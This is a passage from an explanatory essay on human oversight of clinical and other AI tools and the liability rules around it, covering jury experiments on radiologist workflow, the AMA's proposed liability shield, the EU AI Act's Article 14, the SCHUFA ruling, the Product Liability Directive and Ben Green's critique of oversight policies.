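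The team next studied whether the radiologist's way of working affects liability, in a paper published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI program correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a drug for clots, and suffers permanent brain damage because of the missed bleed.

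Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the program's flag, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, he read it first without the program and then again with it, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. That is close to the 56% who did so in the earlier study when there was no program.

In the second version, unlike the first, the radiologist looked twice and formed his own view before seeing the flag. Participants may have been impressed by the extra effort or by his independent judgment. A third version, in which he looked twice with the flag on the screen both times, would help separate these explanations. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the program misses the abnormality.

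In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off in which a second reading takes more time but lowers legal risk. It is unclear whether patients benefit, because the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the story, and the experiments discussed earlier gave mixed results on whether judging first makes people more accurate. A hospital could pay for a second reading mainly because it looks careful to a jury.

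### What an invented case leaves out

Participants in these studies each read a short story alone and answered a question about the doctor's conduct. Real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses, argue with one another, and often have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors would normally hear one expert in favour of taking the system's advice and another against it. Because jurors can change one another's minds, a patient who has 75% of individuals on her side would not necessarily win 75% of trials. The comparisons between groups are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

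Even those comparisons come from a few stories about cancer and brain scans. People might judge a doctor differently in a case with different stakes or less time to decide. The studies also don't show how much money a jury would award.

They may still be useful outside the courtroom. Lawyers settle claims based on the verdict they expect, and hospitals and insurers may write their policies on the same basis.

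### When overruling carries more risk than complying

Jurors' views affect the value of oversight only if doctors respond to them. None of these studies observed doctors at work, but Baird thinks the incentive is clear. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A patient's lawyer may find the evidence easily, since some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

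A doctor's legal risk depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient, as well as on how harshly a jury would judge that choice. Suppose that, if the patient were harmed, a jury would find against her 70% of the time if she had overruled the system and 40% of the time if she had complied. Overruling would still be legally safer if it made harm less than four-sevenths as likely as complying would. A doctor who is sure the advice is wrong therefore has little legal reason to follow it. The jury's greater harshness towards overruling matters most when she thinks the system is probably wrong but isn't sure.

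Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes the doctor in the earlier example defer to the system in half of the 52 disagreements where she would otherwise have kept her own answer, whether or not it was right. She loses 18 right answers and gains 8, so her score with the system falls from 920 to 910. This halves the value of her oversight, which would fall to zero if she deferred every time.

The same pressure would help a less discerning doctor. The one who scored 888 kept her own answer in 84 disagreements with the AI and was right in only 36 of them. If she accepted the AI's answer in half of them, she would lose 18 right answers and gain 24, so her score would rise to 894. Legal pressure to comply therefore does the most harm to the accuracy of the doctors whose oversight is most valuable.

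A doctor who doesn't want to overrule a flag can also order another test. Suppose a test causes a patient 1 unit of harm, in risk and discomfort, and a missed disease causes 20, so that testing is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 5%. If the doctor counts a possible lawsuit over a missed disease as another 20 units, she will test whenever the chance is above 2.5%. Testing 1,000 patients with a 3% chance of disease would cause 1,000 units of harm and prevent 600. The patients would be worse off overall, but few would sue over an unnecessary test.

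Bail judges may feel a similar pressure, which would fit Albright's explanation of why recommendations change their decisions.

### A shield for doctors

Doctors disagree about who should be liable. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted final responsibility even when they used AI, though some wanted to share it if they had followed the system's instructions properly. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

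The question of liability has become more urgent as doctors use AI more. In an American Medical Association survey of American physicians (*AMA*, 2026), 81% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. Clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory changes they thought essential to building trust in these tools.

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, adopted a policy of campaigning for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). The policy also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, should be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, links the campaign to growing uncertainty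 about what counts as negligence.

An AMA framework from October had already divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also targets indemnification clauses, which make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses. Such a clause could leave a hospital paying for a developer's mistake even after a court held the developer liable.

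The best argument for shifting liability to developers is that they can do more to prevent certain harms. A developer can test a program on thousands of scans, discover that it fails on blurred ones, and fix it for every hospital at once. A doctor sees only her own patients and usually can't inspect the program. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to look for such problems and to warn people about the ones it can't fix. A separate AMA framework for AI agents, described in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, follows similar reasoning. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

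By the same reasoning, doctors should keep some of the liability. The developer doesn't know that this patient has bled before, unless someone recorded it and the program uses it. If doctors were never liable for accepting a recommendation that obviously didn't suit the patient, they would have less reason to check.

The shield's effect would also depend on its breadth. A narrow shield would prevent a jury from treating the rejected recommendation as proof of negligence, but leave the doctor liable for an ordinary careless mistake. That would remove most of the pressure to comply. A broad shield would protect her even if she dismissed a correct flag without looking at the scan, so it would also remove a good reason to take the flag seriously.

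Even narrow legal protection for doctors may go too far if it keeps jurors from hearing about the program's flag, because the flag was evidence that a reasonable doctor would have considered. Jurors could instead hear about the flag, how often the program's flags are false, and what the doctor did after she saw this one.

A shield combined with liability for defective products would also leave some injured patients with nobody to sue. A program that is right 90% of the time, as its developer promised, isn't necessarily defective when it makes a mistake, and a doctor who reasonably follows it isn't negligent. The AMA represents physicians, and its proposal protects them better than it protects these patients. A compensation fund could pay the patients without proof of fault, but the developer would then have less reason to improve the program unless it had to pay more into the fund when the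 program made more mistakes.

### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

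Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

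Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't determine who pays when oversight fails. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so a patient who accuses a doctor of negligence still relies on national law. A hospital's failure to train its staff might help the patient's case. The Act could also work against the doctor, because the developer can argue that the doctor had a way to override the system and should have used it.

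### When a score is already a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision.

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's production of a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the decision to applicants, and it would not have the agency's information about the score.

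The right has exceptions, for example when the applicant explicitly consents or when national law authorises the decision and protects her interests. The court left the German court to decide whether German law met the second condition.

The judgment means that an agency can't avoid the rule just because a person at the bank makes the final decision. It doesn't specify how strongly the lender must draw on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, which is good evidence that the lender relies on it if the lender knows little else about the applicant. In other settings, a high rate of agreement can mislead, as the Dane County bail trial showed. A regulator could learn how much a bank relies on a score by asking its loan officers to judge some applications without the score and seeing how many decisions change.

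### Defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers physical harm has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it wasn't as safe as people were entitled to expect or as the law required, and that the defect caused the harm. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

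Both can be hard to prove when nobody can see how a system reached its output. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, identifies this as one of the main legal difficulties. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

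The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming a doctor. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer is still liable to the patient for all of it. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that. This is close to what the AMA wants for defective products, except that European patients can still sue a careless doctor.

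Under the directive, a mistake by a generally accurate program may not be a defect, for the reason already given. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help Ms. Novak, whose lender refused her because of another woman's missed payment.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they can't reliably tell good advice from bad. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency that would never let such an algorithm decide alone can adopt it by promising that an official will check its output. If something goes wrong, the agency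 can blame the official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that a court could leave the power to override with the few judges who use it well, as some of those Angelova and colleagues studied did, even if most people don't. Green can accept this, because identifying those judges would take the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. But it does mean that the evidence has to come from the people who will do the job, and not only from experiments on other people.

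A stronger objection is that oversight has purposes other than catching mistakes, such as giving a hearing and reasons to someone refused a benefit. An official could do this well even if she rarely improved on the algorithm's accuracy. But she would need time to listen and the power to change the result, so an agency relying on this purpose would still have to show that she had both.

Governments might also ignore Green's demand for evidence and drop the requirement for oversight. People would then face the same flawed algorithms with no official to appeal to. This is a reason to keep the existing rules until something better replaces them, but it doesn't show that they work well.

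Article 14 goes further than many policies that Green criticises, because it names automation bias and requires oversight to be effective. But it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a system's mistakes. A developer could measure this by inserting known errors into a trial, as Schlicker and colleagues did with heart sounds, and counting how many the overseers find. The postponement leaves time for such trials before the duties apply.
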